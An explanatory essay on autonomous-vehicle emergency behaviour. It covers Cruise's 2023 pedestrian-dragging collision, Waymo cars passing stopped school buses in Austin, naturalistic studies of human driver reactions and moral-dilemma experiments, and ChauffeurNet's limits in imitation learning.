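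The most detailed account of what followed comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with California regulators, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise had dealt with officials. The woman landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The car braked only in the last quarter of a second and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its front left wheel ran over her, and the car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

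Cruise had programmed the car to respond to a collision according to its estimated severity, which depended partly on where on the car the impact occurred. A serious frontal impact with a person called for an emergency stop. After some less serious collisions, the car would pull over into the outermost lane. Pulling over makes sense after a sideswipe by another car, because stopping in moving traffic could cause a second crash.

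The software used the woman's last tracked position to work out where the car had hit her. She was lying in front of the car, but the lidar sensors could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.

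Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's failed because it misjudged where the pedestrian was. Its uncertainty about what it had hit did not affect its response, because its collision rules treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The software briefly detected her legs under the car but did not track them, although they were visible to a side camera the whole time. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

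### What a driver would have known

Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have realized the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. A driver who had watched the woman fall in front of the car would also have had a good idea where she was. But a driver who knows that someone has been hit may still behave badly, as the Nissan's driver did by leaving the scene.

It is less clear whether a human driver would have hit her in the first place. According to Exponent, the car could have avoided her if it had begun braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before that impact, so a driver who saw the first collision would have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking.

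Exponent assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It added 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking, which brought the total above the 2.9 seconds available, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian. But adding the full braking time is misleading, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. By Exponent's own estimate of the last moment to brake, a driver who responded in 2 seconds would just have stopped in time. Most of the 2-to-3-second range is still too slow, so Exponent's conclusion is reasonable.

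Exponent's suggestion that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman is harder to accept. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, the car would have had 1.8 seconds left. Its software predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman, but when planning the car's own path, it did not consider that the two might collide. Cruise nevertheless said in its public statement that the car "unavoidably struck her". Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that much of its analysis is redacted.

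Recordings of human driving would have helped less in San Francisco than in Tempe. Very few show a driver running someone over, and in some of those the driver would leave. The most useful thing a good driver does after such a collision is get out and look, which behaviour cloning cannot copy if the network can only steer, brake and accelerate. The network could learn to stay still, but it would need many examples of collisions to learn when. It would be much simpler to write a rule that the car must not move until a person has checked underneath it.

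A remote assistant might have helped. According to notes from an internal Cruise review, one could "see and hear the bumps", although Quinn Emanuel could not interview that person. But the car waited less than a tenth of a second before moving off, so it had no time to get an answer from anyone.

The formula for false alarms also applies to the decision to move. Staying still unnecessarily might block a lane for a while, whereas moving with someone under the car could kill them. If moving in that case is 1,000 times as bad as staying still unnecessarily, the car should stay still unless it is more than 99.9% sure that nobody is there.

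California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met with regulators the morning after the collision. Cruise's representatives tried to show a full video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The firm concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned and that the company later laid off 24% of its staff.

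Cruise stopped its driverless cars on October 26 and recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the defect as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise said in Autonomous Vehicle International that it had installed a fix in its supervised test cars.

### Do two failures show a general weakness?

The two collisions show that a fixed emergency response can fail badly, but not how often it does. They are also a biased sample, because an uneventful stop at the roadside after a minor scrape rarely leads to a published investigation. Cruise said that the San Francisco collision was its first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles. If injuries follow a Poisson distribution, one injury in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000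 miles.

Two other Cruise recalls provide some further evidence of software misreading traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) concerns software that could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, and the 2024 recall concerned braking for risks that were not there. Only in the braking recall was the car's response itself dangerous when the software was wrong.

A better reason to expect the problem elsewhere is that emergencies often make a scene harder for software to interpret. People fall, cars block the view, and objects move in ways that are rare in ordinary traffic. Software that locates pedestrians accurately 99.9% of the time may do much worse when someone is lying against the bumper. Replacing the written rule with a trained network might not help, because its training data would contain few such scenes.

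However, Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that automated emergency responses often work. Braking is usually right whether the object ahead is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car, so the software can misclassify it and still respond well. Uber's rule delayed braking until the software was more certain of the danger, and Cruise's rule moved a stopped car based on one estimate of where a person was. Emergency rules are therefore weakest when they delay or end a cautious action because of an uncertain reading. Staying still is not always the cautious choice, though, since a car that has a minor collision on a railway crossing needs to move.

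## Robotaxis and stopped school buses in Austin

A driver who meets a stopped school bus has a clear rule to follow and usually plenty of time to follow it. Yet Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed stopped buses in Austin, Texas, during the 2025–26 school year, sometimes while children were boarding or crossing. Waymo says none of the cars hit anyone.

Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, and to wait until the bus moves again or the lights stop flashing. Oncoming drivers may continue only if something other than painted lines, such as a raised median, separates them from the bus.

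A large fleet meets many stopped school buses, even though a single car can drive for hours without meeting one. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The fleet was driving about two million miles a week the previous autumn, which works out to roughly one encounter every 200 to 1,000 miles. Not every bus would have been loading, but Waymo had far more chances to learn how to handle stopped school buses than it has to learn how to handle true dilemmas.

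### Nineteen violations and a software update

Cameras on Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) buses film vehicles that pass the stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. They recorded Waymo cars doing this 19 times between August 19 and November 14, 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

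Federal regulators opened their investigation on October 17, 2025, starting with a case in Atlanta. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes a car that came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed a group of these incidents to a software release dated August 20. The company designs its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes wrongly classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

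Waymo corrected its software between November 5 and 17 so that staying still for a bus with active signals takes priority over getting out of the way. Its December 10 recall of 3,067 vehicles brought no further update, because every car already had the correction. Violations after the recall therefore show how the November software performed.

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (November 20, 2025), Austin ISD's lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. They complained that five violations had happened after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. But all five happened by November 14, when some cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo refused to suspend service.

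The violations after November 17 are harder to excuse. On December 1, a car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total.

### The morning of January 12

The best-documented case is in the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes each way and a left-turn lane, but no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

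An empty Waymo car coming the other way in the left through-lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo.

The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane to the car's right. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route.

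### When the human gives the wrong answer

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless car, which continues to drive itself. This can't help when a child runs out and the car has less than a second to brake, but it should work much better at a stopped school bus, where the car can wait for an answer. On East Oltorf Street, the car waited but was given the wrong answer.

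The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake. The agent may have seen a poor image, or a frame in which the flashing lights were dark. The agent also had to give only one fact about the bus, and a wrong answer removed the car's reason to stay stopped. Requiring the agent to confirm instead that the stop arms were folded away and no children were near the road would have given more chances to catch the error.

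How much should one answer count? Suppose that the software puts the probability of active signals at p, and that agents answer wrongly a fraction e of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

p/(1 − p) × e/(1 − e)

If the software was 95% sure that the signals were active and agents are wrong 2% of the time, there is a 28% chance that the signals are active even after an agent answers "No". If the software was only 50% sure, the chance is 2%. By the same reasoning as for false alarms, if passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should wait unless the chance is below about 1%, so it should wait in both cases. When the software is 50% sure, a "No" would justify moving only if agents were wrong less than 1% of the time.

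These numbers are only illustrative, and Waymo's agents may be more accurate. But agents mainly handle scenes that are hard for the software to interpret, and the cause, such as glare or a blocked view, may also make the same images hard for a person. An agent's accuracy on easy scenes is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on these harder ones.

A safer system would let an agent keep a car stopped, but if the car's cameras show a stop arm, it would not let the car move just because one agent says it can. A bus with a broken stop arm could then leave the car stuck for a while, but a second agent could check the scene.

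### What the other drivers did

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses in Austin, as five did that morning. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported that the district had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August 2025. In *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), the district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, put the total at a little over 7,000, down from 10,000 to 12,000 a year before the current camera program. It is unclear whether his figure covers a full year. With 519 buses, the two citation totals imply that drivers illegally pass each bus once every 5 to 13 school days on average.

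Recordings of ordinary traffic in Austin would therefore show some drivers stopping for school buses and others illegally passing them. A bus makes many stops a day, so everyone obeys the law at most of them, but a network trained by behaviour cloning can still go wrong. Suppose 20 recorded drivers approach identical stopped buses, and 19 stop while one drives past at 30 mph. The squared error that behaviour cloning minimizes is smallest when the network outputs the average speed, 1.5 mph, so the car would creep past the children, which none of the drivers did.

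A network that learns the probability of each action can avoid this by choosing the most common one, which is to stop. That works only where most drivers obey the law. If most drivers in the recordings follow once a few cars have passed a bus, passing becomes the most common action in the situation on East Oltorf Street. Engineers can filter violations out of the recordings the car learns to copy, but they should keep those violations for training its predictions, because a car waiting at a bus must predict that others will drive past.

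No published evidence shows that Waymo's cars learned to pass buses from people. Waymo attributes the fault to a conflict between two behaviors it had designed into the cars. On January 12, the car also stayed still while four human drivers went by, which simple copying doesn't easily explain. It moved only after the agent answered.

Waymo has cited human drivers' violations in its defence, and Peña said he was confident that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Waymo's 19 violations were about one in 350 of the district's citations. Over the 18 months to June 2026, its cars averaged nearly 40,000 miles a day in Austin. If the city's roughly one million residents drive the national average of about 25 miles a day, Waymo accounted for about one mile in 650. By that measure, its cars illegally passed stopped school buses almost twice as often per mile as human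 drivers did. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it ignores when and where the cars drove, but it does not support Peña's claim for the autumn of 2025.

### Why a fix may not carry over

A car can pass a stopped bus for several reasons, and the November update mainly addressed one. Waymo linked 12 citations, all between September 25 and November 14, to the fault it described in the recall. Austin alone had 19 violations by then, so at least seven had another cause. Hafezizadeh said that some cars did not stop before passing, whereas the recall concerned cars that stopped or slowed and then drove on.

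The violation counts are consistent with a fix that worked but covered only the recalled fault. If all 12 citations came from Austin, that fault caused about 1.7 violations a week and everything else caused about one every two weeks. Over the roughly five and a half school weeks between November 17 and mid-January, there would have been about three violations if the fix worked perfectly and about 12 if it did nothing. The district counted five. If some of the 12 citations came from Atlanta, those two estimates move closer together, but five is still closer to the estimate for a working fix.

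The remaining incidents show that the same violation can have different causes. In Atlanta, Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible to its car, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. A rule that the car must stay still for active signals has no effect if the software doesn't detect that they are active. On East Oltorf Street, the car had stopped correctly, but the agent's answer would have switched off the same rule. In all these scenes, even with the lights out of view, a person who understands that children may be crossing has a reason to wait that software trained to respond to a particular pattern of lights may lack.

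In early December, Waymo tried to collect more examples by bringing two cars to a school district parking lot, where Hafezizadeh provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo told Austin officials it was gathering data on "various light patterns and conditions". Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed.

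That is not surprising, because the number of combinations grows quickly with each feature of the scene that varies. If six features, such as the make of bus, the direction of approach, the number of lanes, the light, what blocks the view and what other drivers are doing, can each take three values, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. At one run every two minutes, four hours is enough for 120. Simulation can cover many more, but only the variations that engineers think to include, and they might not have thought of an agent giving the wrong answer.

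Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on March 25, and the NTSB added the case to the investigation it began in January, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported. The NTSB expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months. The agency can recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

NHTSA can order a recall. On November 6, 2026, it closed its first investigation and opened a new one, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, though it has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If that total includes Austin's 19, at least 20 more must have happened after the update, several times the number the district had reported by mid-January. The period since the update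 is much longer than the period before it, so a majority does not mean violations became more frequent.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). With no citations in about 20 school weeks, the 3/n formula implies that the rate is now probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of Austin's rate in the autumn of 2025. This is good evidence of improvement where buses carry cameras, but Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that there are probably many more violations in places where buses have no cameras. The first incident that Waymo traced to the recalled fault, on September 22, 2025, also led to no citation, and the company found it by monitoring its own cars.

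## What human drivers do in the last second before a crash

Software that learns from recordings of people can copy only what those people did. Most of them drive well in ordinary traffic. To learn what drivers do in emergencies, researchers long relied on police reports, which suggest that most drivers do nothing before they crash. Cameras inside cars have since shown that drivers who are looking at the road nearly always react, usually by braking.

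### What the cameras recorded

Many of the best recordings come from SHRP 2 (the second Strategic Highway Research Program), an American project that fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 people and recorded about 40 million miles of driving. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) combined rear-end conflicts from SHRP 2 with recordings from commercial fleets in the United States and Africa. This gave 323 usable events (99 crashes and 224 near-crashes).

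The drivers braked in 309 of these events (96%), sometimes while also steering. Four only steered. Ten did nothing, and all ten crashed.

The 96% figure overstates how reliably people respond, because a near-crash is defined as an event that requires a rapid manoeuvre, so a driver who did nothing and still avoided a crash would rarely be counted. In the crashes alone, 90% of drivers braked. Markkula and colleagues also excluded 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at impact or at the closest approach. If all 11 were crashes in which the driver did nothing, the share of crashes without a response would rise from 10% to 19%.

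Both figures are far below the 68% that Kaplan and Prato found in a national crash database in 2012. Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues (2021) dispute that number in *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes*, because such databases rely on witnesses and skid marks and list more than 60% of drivers' responses as "unknown".

Sarkar and colleagues studied 286 rear-end events from SHRP 2. The driver only braked in 255 of them, and braked and steered into another lane in the other 31. Drivers had a clear escape path in 180 events, so at most 17% of those who could have changed lanes did so. The drivers who only braked did not necessarily choose badly, since 278 of the 286 drivers avoided a crash.

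They also trained a model to predict which drivers would steer, and reported that it was right 96% of the time on events held back for testing. That figure is probably too high, because the test seems to have included copies of events the model had already seen. They had only 29 usable steering events and copied them at random until they had 232, which is a common way to make up for a shortage of rare events but adds no new information about what drivers do. The exact score, 95.86%, is 139 out of 145, and 145 is 30% of the enlarged dataset rather than of the original one.

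### Why drivers have no standard reaction time

Safety researchers used to treat reaction time as a trait of the driver that carried over between situations. In a much-cited 2000 review, Green put it at 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for a hazard the driver expects, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one, such as brake lights coming on, and 1.5 seconds for a complete surprise.

The recordings do not fit this. As a car gets closer to the one ahead, the image of that car on the driver's retina grows. If the image spans an angle θ and grows at a rate θ̇, the time left before a collision, at the current closing speed, is roughly

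T = θ/θ̇

Markkula and colleagues found that most drivers braked within about a second of seeing that T had fallen to 5 seconds. In 142 events, the driver was looking away when T reached 5 seconds. All but one of these drivers began braking within a second of looking back, and on average they took 0.42 seconds. Drivers who had been watching the whole time were often slower by this measure. Of these 122 drivers, 18% took more than a second, though another 16% had braked before T reached 5 seconds. Drivers who look up late usually find a more urgent situation, and people brake sooner when a situation is more urgent.

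*Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains response timing with the surprise-based approach behind NIEON, Waymo's reference driver. Suppose two cars are approaching a red light. The driver behind expects the car ahead to brake and may already be slowing down, so it makes little sense to measure response time from when its brake lights come on. On an open road, the same lights contradict what the driver expected. The paper cites a review of braking experiments in which average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The time gap between the cars when the first one braked explained 88% of the variation.

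The driver brakes once the evidence has moved that expectation past a threshold. One way to write each step is Bayes' rule:

new odds of braking = old odds × P(evidence | braking)/P(evidence | not braking)

In a hypothetical example, a driver starts out 95% sure that the car ahead will keep going, and brakes once 95% sure that it is stopping. If each tenth of a second brings evidence that is three times as likely when the car is stopping as when it isn't, the driver needs 0.6 seconds. If the evidence is only 1.5 times as likely, because the car is far off and its image is growing slowly, the driver needs 1.5 seconds. Near a red light, the same driver might start out 50% sure that the car will stop, and would then need only 0.3 seconds with the stronger evidence. One person's reaction time can therefore vary with what they expect and how strong the evidence is.

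A lower threshold makes the driver react faster but also brake more often for harmless events. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off with false alarms.

The surprise account fits the recordings much better than a fixed reaction time does, but its weakness is that someone has to judge when the surprising evidence began. In the simpler version of the model, people make this judgment by watching video and following written rules, and two careful viewers could differ by a few tenths of a second.

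### When the way out is uncertain

Braking is nearly always right when the car ahead slows down. An oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane is harder to respond to, because the best response depends on where it goes next. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) surprised each driver in a simulator once with such a car, which followed one of three paths. Drivers reliably took a way out when the car's path left them a fairly certain one, but when they could not tell where the car was heading, they were less decisive and typically crashed.

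In an earlier simulator experiment by Li, Rakotonirainy and Yan, reviewed by Johnson and colleagues, an oncoming car cut across the driver's lane. About half of the drivers only braked, and most of these crashed. A third steered left, behind the car, and all of them avoided a crash. They waited an average of 3.38 seconds before steering, compared with 1.41 seconds for those who steered right, who typically crashed.

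Johnson and colleagues warn against using hindsight to judge the drivers who steered right, since doing so would have worked if the oncoming car had swung back into its own lane. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes how drivers in these conflicts usually wait between the stimulus and their response. The pause may therefore be a sensible way to get more information, and a network that copied it would also have to learn what the driver was waiting to see.

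Drivers get better at avoiding collisions in emergencies with practice. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment by Weber and colleagues in which drivers collided much more often in the first of eight emergencies than in the later ones. Almost all drivers in a real emergency have had no such practice.

### What experience changes

Experience seems to matter more before an emergency than during one. In SHRP 2 figures from VTTI, Virginia Tech's transportation institute, teenagers had rear-end near-crashes at twice the adult rate per mile and nearly ran off the road at five times the adult rate, though the two groups had similar rates at intersections. But CHOP, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that the type of evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, did not differ significantly by age.

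One explanation is that experienced drivers spot a hazard earlier and deal with it before it becomes a near-crash. The evidence for this is indirect, because a teenager may notice a slowing car as early as anyone but follow too closely, and age is only a rough stand-in for experience. There is clearer evidence that acting early helps. According to CHOP, drivers in near-crashes had more time left when they braked than drivers who crashed.

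### Choosing whom to hit in virtual reality

Nobody can stage a true dilemma on a real road, so psychologists have used virtual reality. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 105 people drove a simulated car on a two-lane suburban road. Obstacles came out of the fog in both lanes, or sometimes in only one, and participants used arrow keys to choose a lane. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals and people. Participants had four seconds to choose in one set of trials and one second in another.

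The researchers gave each obstacle a value, v, estimated from the choices. The probability that a driver spares A rather than B is then

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(v_A − v_B)))

leaving aside small preferences for one lane over the other. A boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12, which gives the boy a 65% chance. With four seconds to choose, the model predicted 91.6% of choices correctly. A simpler model that gave all single humans the same value did about as well, so the evidence that people were weighing a child against an adult is weak.

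When people had one second to choose, the model's accuracy fell to 80.8%. They also made obvious mistakes more often. When one lane was empty, they hit the obstacle in the other lane 12.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% in the slower trials. Each person faced an empty lane about once at each speed, so these rates represent roughly 12 mistakes and three mistakes, respectively.

Those mistakes could account for most of the lost consistency. If people pressed the wrong key as often in every trial as they did in trials with an empty lane, those errors alone would have reduced the model's accuracy from 91.6% to about 83.5%, three-quarters of the total drop. Time pressure seems mainly to have stopped people from carrying out their choices, with little sign that it changed their values.

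In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017, published in a journal in 2019), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues ran a larger experiment and analysed the choices of 189 people, who had four seconds for each one. When one adult stood in one lane and two or six in the other, only seven participants hit the larger group. With one against four, 12 did. Most participants also spared younger people over older ones, and most would drive onto a pavement and hit one person to save a group in the road.

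In another set of trials, one lane led off a cliff and a group of two to seven people stood in the other. About half of the participants consistently drove off the cliff, even when the group had only two people. Their own lives were not actually at stake, however. Some said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill the people in the other lane, so they may have seen the choice as one between their own death and someone else's injury.

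That car was travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, and the people ahead came into view about 55 metres away. A real driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked hard would have stopped in about 22 metres, so the dilemma existed only because the experimenters had taken away the brakes.

The choices people made in four seconds count as judgement. They followed a consistent order, and *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compared virtual reality with written questions, found only minor differences between the answers. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review from December 2025, describes virtual reality as useful because it makes people feel present and brings out more emotion, but the extra realism seems to have changed little in these traffic dilemmas. It can matter in other dilemmas. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 10% of people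 endorsed pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram when asked on paper, but up to 70% pushed the stranger in virtual reality.

The one-second choices look like the same judgement, made less accurately. We can learn little from either version about the last second before a real crash, because the participants knew a choice was coming and did not have to notice a hazard first. A driver who looks up, sees brake lights and brakes 0.42 seconds later is acting much more by reflex, with little time to consider who is in the next lane.

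### How rare are true dilemmas?

The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* makes the usual argument that true dilemmas barely happen. To face one, a driver must see the collision coming in time to consider alternatives, have only one other path, which also leads to a fatal collision, and still have time to steer onto that path. The article calls this combination "vanishingly unlikely" and says such crashes never appear in the news or in court decisions, but it offers no crash data.

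Recordings of rear-end conflicts suggest that drivers in them rarely face a true dilemma and usually have little time to consider one. In the events where Markkula and colleagues could time the braking, 54% of drivers were looking away as the threat became urgent, so most had little time to consider anything. In Sarkar and colleagues' sample, 63% had a safe way into another lane. All but eight of the 286 drivers avoided a crash and so had a harmless option, which means at most 3% of the events could have been true dilemmas. But true dilemmas should be least common in rear-end conflicts, because braking usually works. Comparable counts for conflicts with oncoming cars or pedestrians would be a better test.

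The absence of such crashes from the news is weak evidence that they don't happen. A crash report records what a car hit, but seldom what it would have hit otherwise. If a driver swerved to miss a child and struck a cyclist, the report might mention only the cyclist.

Even if true dilemmas make up a very small share of crashes, they could add up. If both paths are fatal, every true dilemma ends in a death, so these dilemmas can't outnumber fatal crashes. About 40,200 people died on American roads in 2016. If 1% of those deaths followed a true dilemma, that would be about 400 a year, or one for every 7.5 billion miles. Almost no driver would ever face one, but there would be more than one a day across the country. The 1% is a guess, and the real share may be far smaller. Dilemmas in which both paths lead only to injuries would be more common.

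### What 100,000 miles of driving contain

Human drivers have 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, according to Teoh and colleagues. As a rough estimate, a training dataset with 100,000 miles of human driving would therefore contain about 0.4 crashes, with a two-in-three chance of containing none. Collecting 1,000 crashes would take nearly 250 million miles. The data would also include minor bumps, which this rate doesn't count.

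Near-crashes are more common, but their rate depends on the definition. If VTTI's rates are per million miles, which seems likely, adults have about nine in 100,000 miles. Sarkar and colleagues' narrower selection of rear-end events gives only one. Even nine would fill very little of the recording. Driving 100,000 miles at an average of 30 mph takes 12 million seconds. If each emergency lasts three seconds, nine add up to less than half a minute, or about one second in 400,000. Behaviour cloning would give them the same share of the training. At one per 7.5 billion miles, a true dilemma would be expected only once in 75,000 datasets of this size.

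Many of the emergency responses would also be poor models to copy. About one driver in ten in the recorded rear-end crashes did nothing. The Mountain-Plains Consortium, a group of American universities, found that drivers who reacted more slowly before a crash also tended to brake less hard, though this is hard to measure because the impact cuts braking short. Drivers who respond early enough tend not to appear in the crash and near-crash records.

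The rest of the dataset shows drivers easing off before the car ahead brakes for a red light, or leaving a longer gap in heavy traffic, thousands of times in 100,000 miles. Human recordings show this part of driving best. But when a driver slows beside a row of parked cars in case a child runs out, the recording does not include that reason, and usually no child appears.

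## ChauffeurNet and the limits of copying human drivers

Researchers at Waymo tested how well a network could drive by copying people. They trained it on 30 million examples from about 60 days of continuous driving by expert human drivers. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) reports that this was not enough. Part of the problem was the shortage of emergencies in the data, but the network also failed at everyday tasks, such as driving around a parked car.

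### What the network could see

ChauffeurNet received simple pictures of the street from above rather than camera images. A separate system made these pictures from the sensor readings, and each covered 80 by 80 metres. One picture showed the lanes, kerbs and stop signs, and others showed the traffic lights, the speed limits and the planned route. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians appeared as boxes. The network also received a trail of dots showing where its own car had been over the past eight seconds.

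The network used these pictures to predict the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart. Other software turned this two-second path into steering and acceleration. Because the network only chose the car's path and speed, errors in perception or vehicle control do not explain its failures.

When trained only to copy human drivers, the network stopped at stop signs and red lights and stayed in its lane. But on narrow streets, it sometimes got stuck behind a parked car or hit it, even though there was room to pass.

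### Disturbances and penalties

The recordings contained no collisions, so the network had no examples of what to avoid. Bansal and colleagues created some by altering recorded paths. They kept the start and end of a path, moved the middle by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees and fitted a smooth curve. Each altered path put the car out of position and then returned it to its lane. These examples counted for a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network would not learn to weave.

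They also added penalties for bad outcomes, including collisions and leaving the road. The collision penalty is

(1/WH) · Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y)

where the sum covers every square in an overhead picture W squares wide and H squares high. B is the probability, according to the network, that its own car will occupy a square, and O is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. The more a planned path overlaps with other road users, the larger the penalty, and training adjusts the network to reduce it.

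This penalty works as a training signal but is a poor measure of harm. Each square is 20 centimetres wide, so a parked car covers about 200 of them and a pedestrian perhaps ten. Driving over the pedestrian would therefore add about a twentieth of the penalty for driving all the way through the car. A planner that used the penalty to choose between the two would hit the pedestrian, though Bansal and colleagues did not design it for true dilemmas.

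They compared five versions of the network in simulation, with 20 variations of each scene:

| Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered from a bad starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | About half the time | Never |
| Copying and disturbances | About half the time | Half the time |
| Copying, disturbances and penalties | About half the time | Half the time |
| The same, with copying given half the weight | About half the time | Always |
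| The same, with copying switched off for half the examples | 10% of the time | Always |

Adding the penalties made little difference until the researchers also reduced the amount of copying. This was probably because some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, so copying trained the network to follow paths that the penalties trained it to avoid. The version that did best with the parked car was trained to copy the human driver in only half of its examples.

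These tests were small, and the 10% figure comes from two collisions in 20 runs. In some runs, the car approached too fast for any driver to get around the obstacle. The same version was also too aggressive behind a slow car, and in two of 20 runs it grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass. It later drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues judged that it could not yet fully compete with conventional planning software.

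Choosing a network by an open-loop test would have meant choosing the wrong one. On 10,000 recorded examples, the copying-only version predicted paths closer to the human ones than the best version did, even though it drove far worse.

### How small errors add up

Bansal and colleagues attribute the failure of pure copying mainly to errors that accumulate as the car drives. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) had already worked out how severe this accumulation can become.

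Suppose a network copies a driver almost perfectly, choosing a wrong action with probability ε at each step in situations like those in the recordings. If a wrong action had no effect on later steps, the network would make εT wrong choices on average over T steps.

If a network trained to copy human drivers steers slightly too far to the right, the car may end up closer to the kerb than any recorded driver was. The network then has no good example to copy, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes the car further off course. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it meets when it drives.

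In the worst case, the car never recovers. The chance of making the first error at a given step is on average no more than ε, and that error can spoil at most T steps. Adding this up over all T steps gives

extra cost ≤ T × ε × T = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, or 20 seconds of driving at five decisions a second, the bound is 10 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. Doubling the time to 40 seconds raises the bound to 40, but raises the figure without compounding only to 0.2.

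Most networks should stay well below this bound. If errors are equally likely at every step and the car never recovers, the average is about five bad steps in 100. To reach 10, the network would have to make all its errors at the start. A 10% chance of going wrong on the first step and no chance afterwards, for example, gives the same average error rate, but that first error can spoil all 100 steps. Real recordings also contain small corrections, which a network can copy.

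More recordings of the same kind reduce ε but do not change how the errors grow. If doubling the data halved ε, the bound would reach 10 after 28 seconds instead of 20.

### Learning from the network's own mistakes

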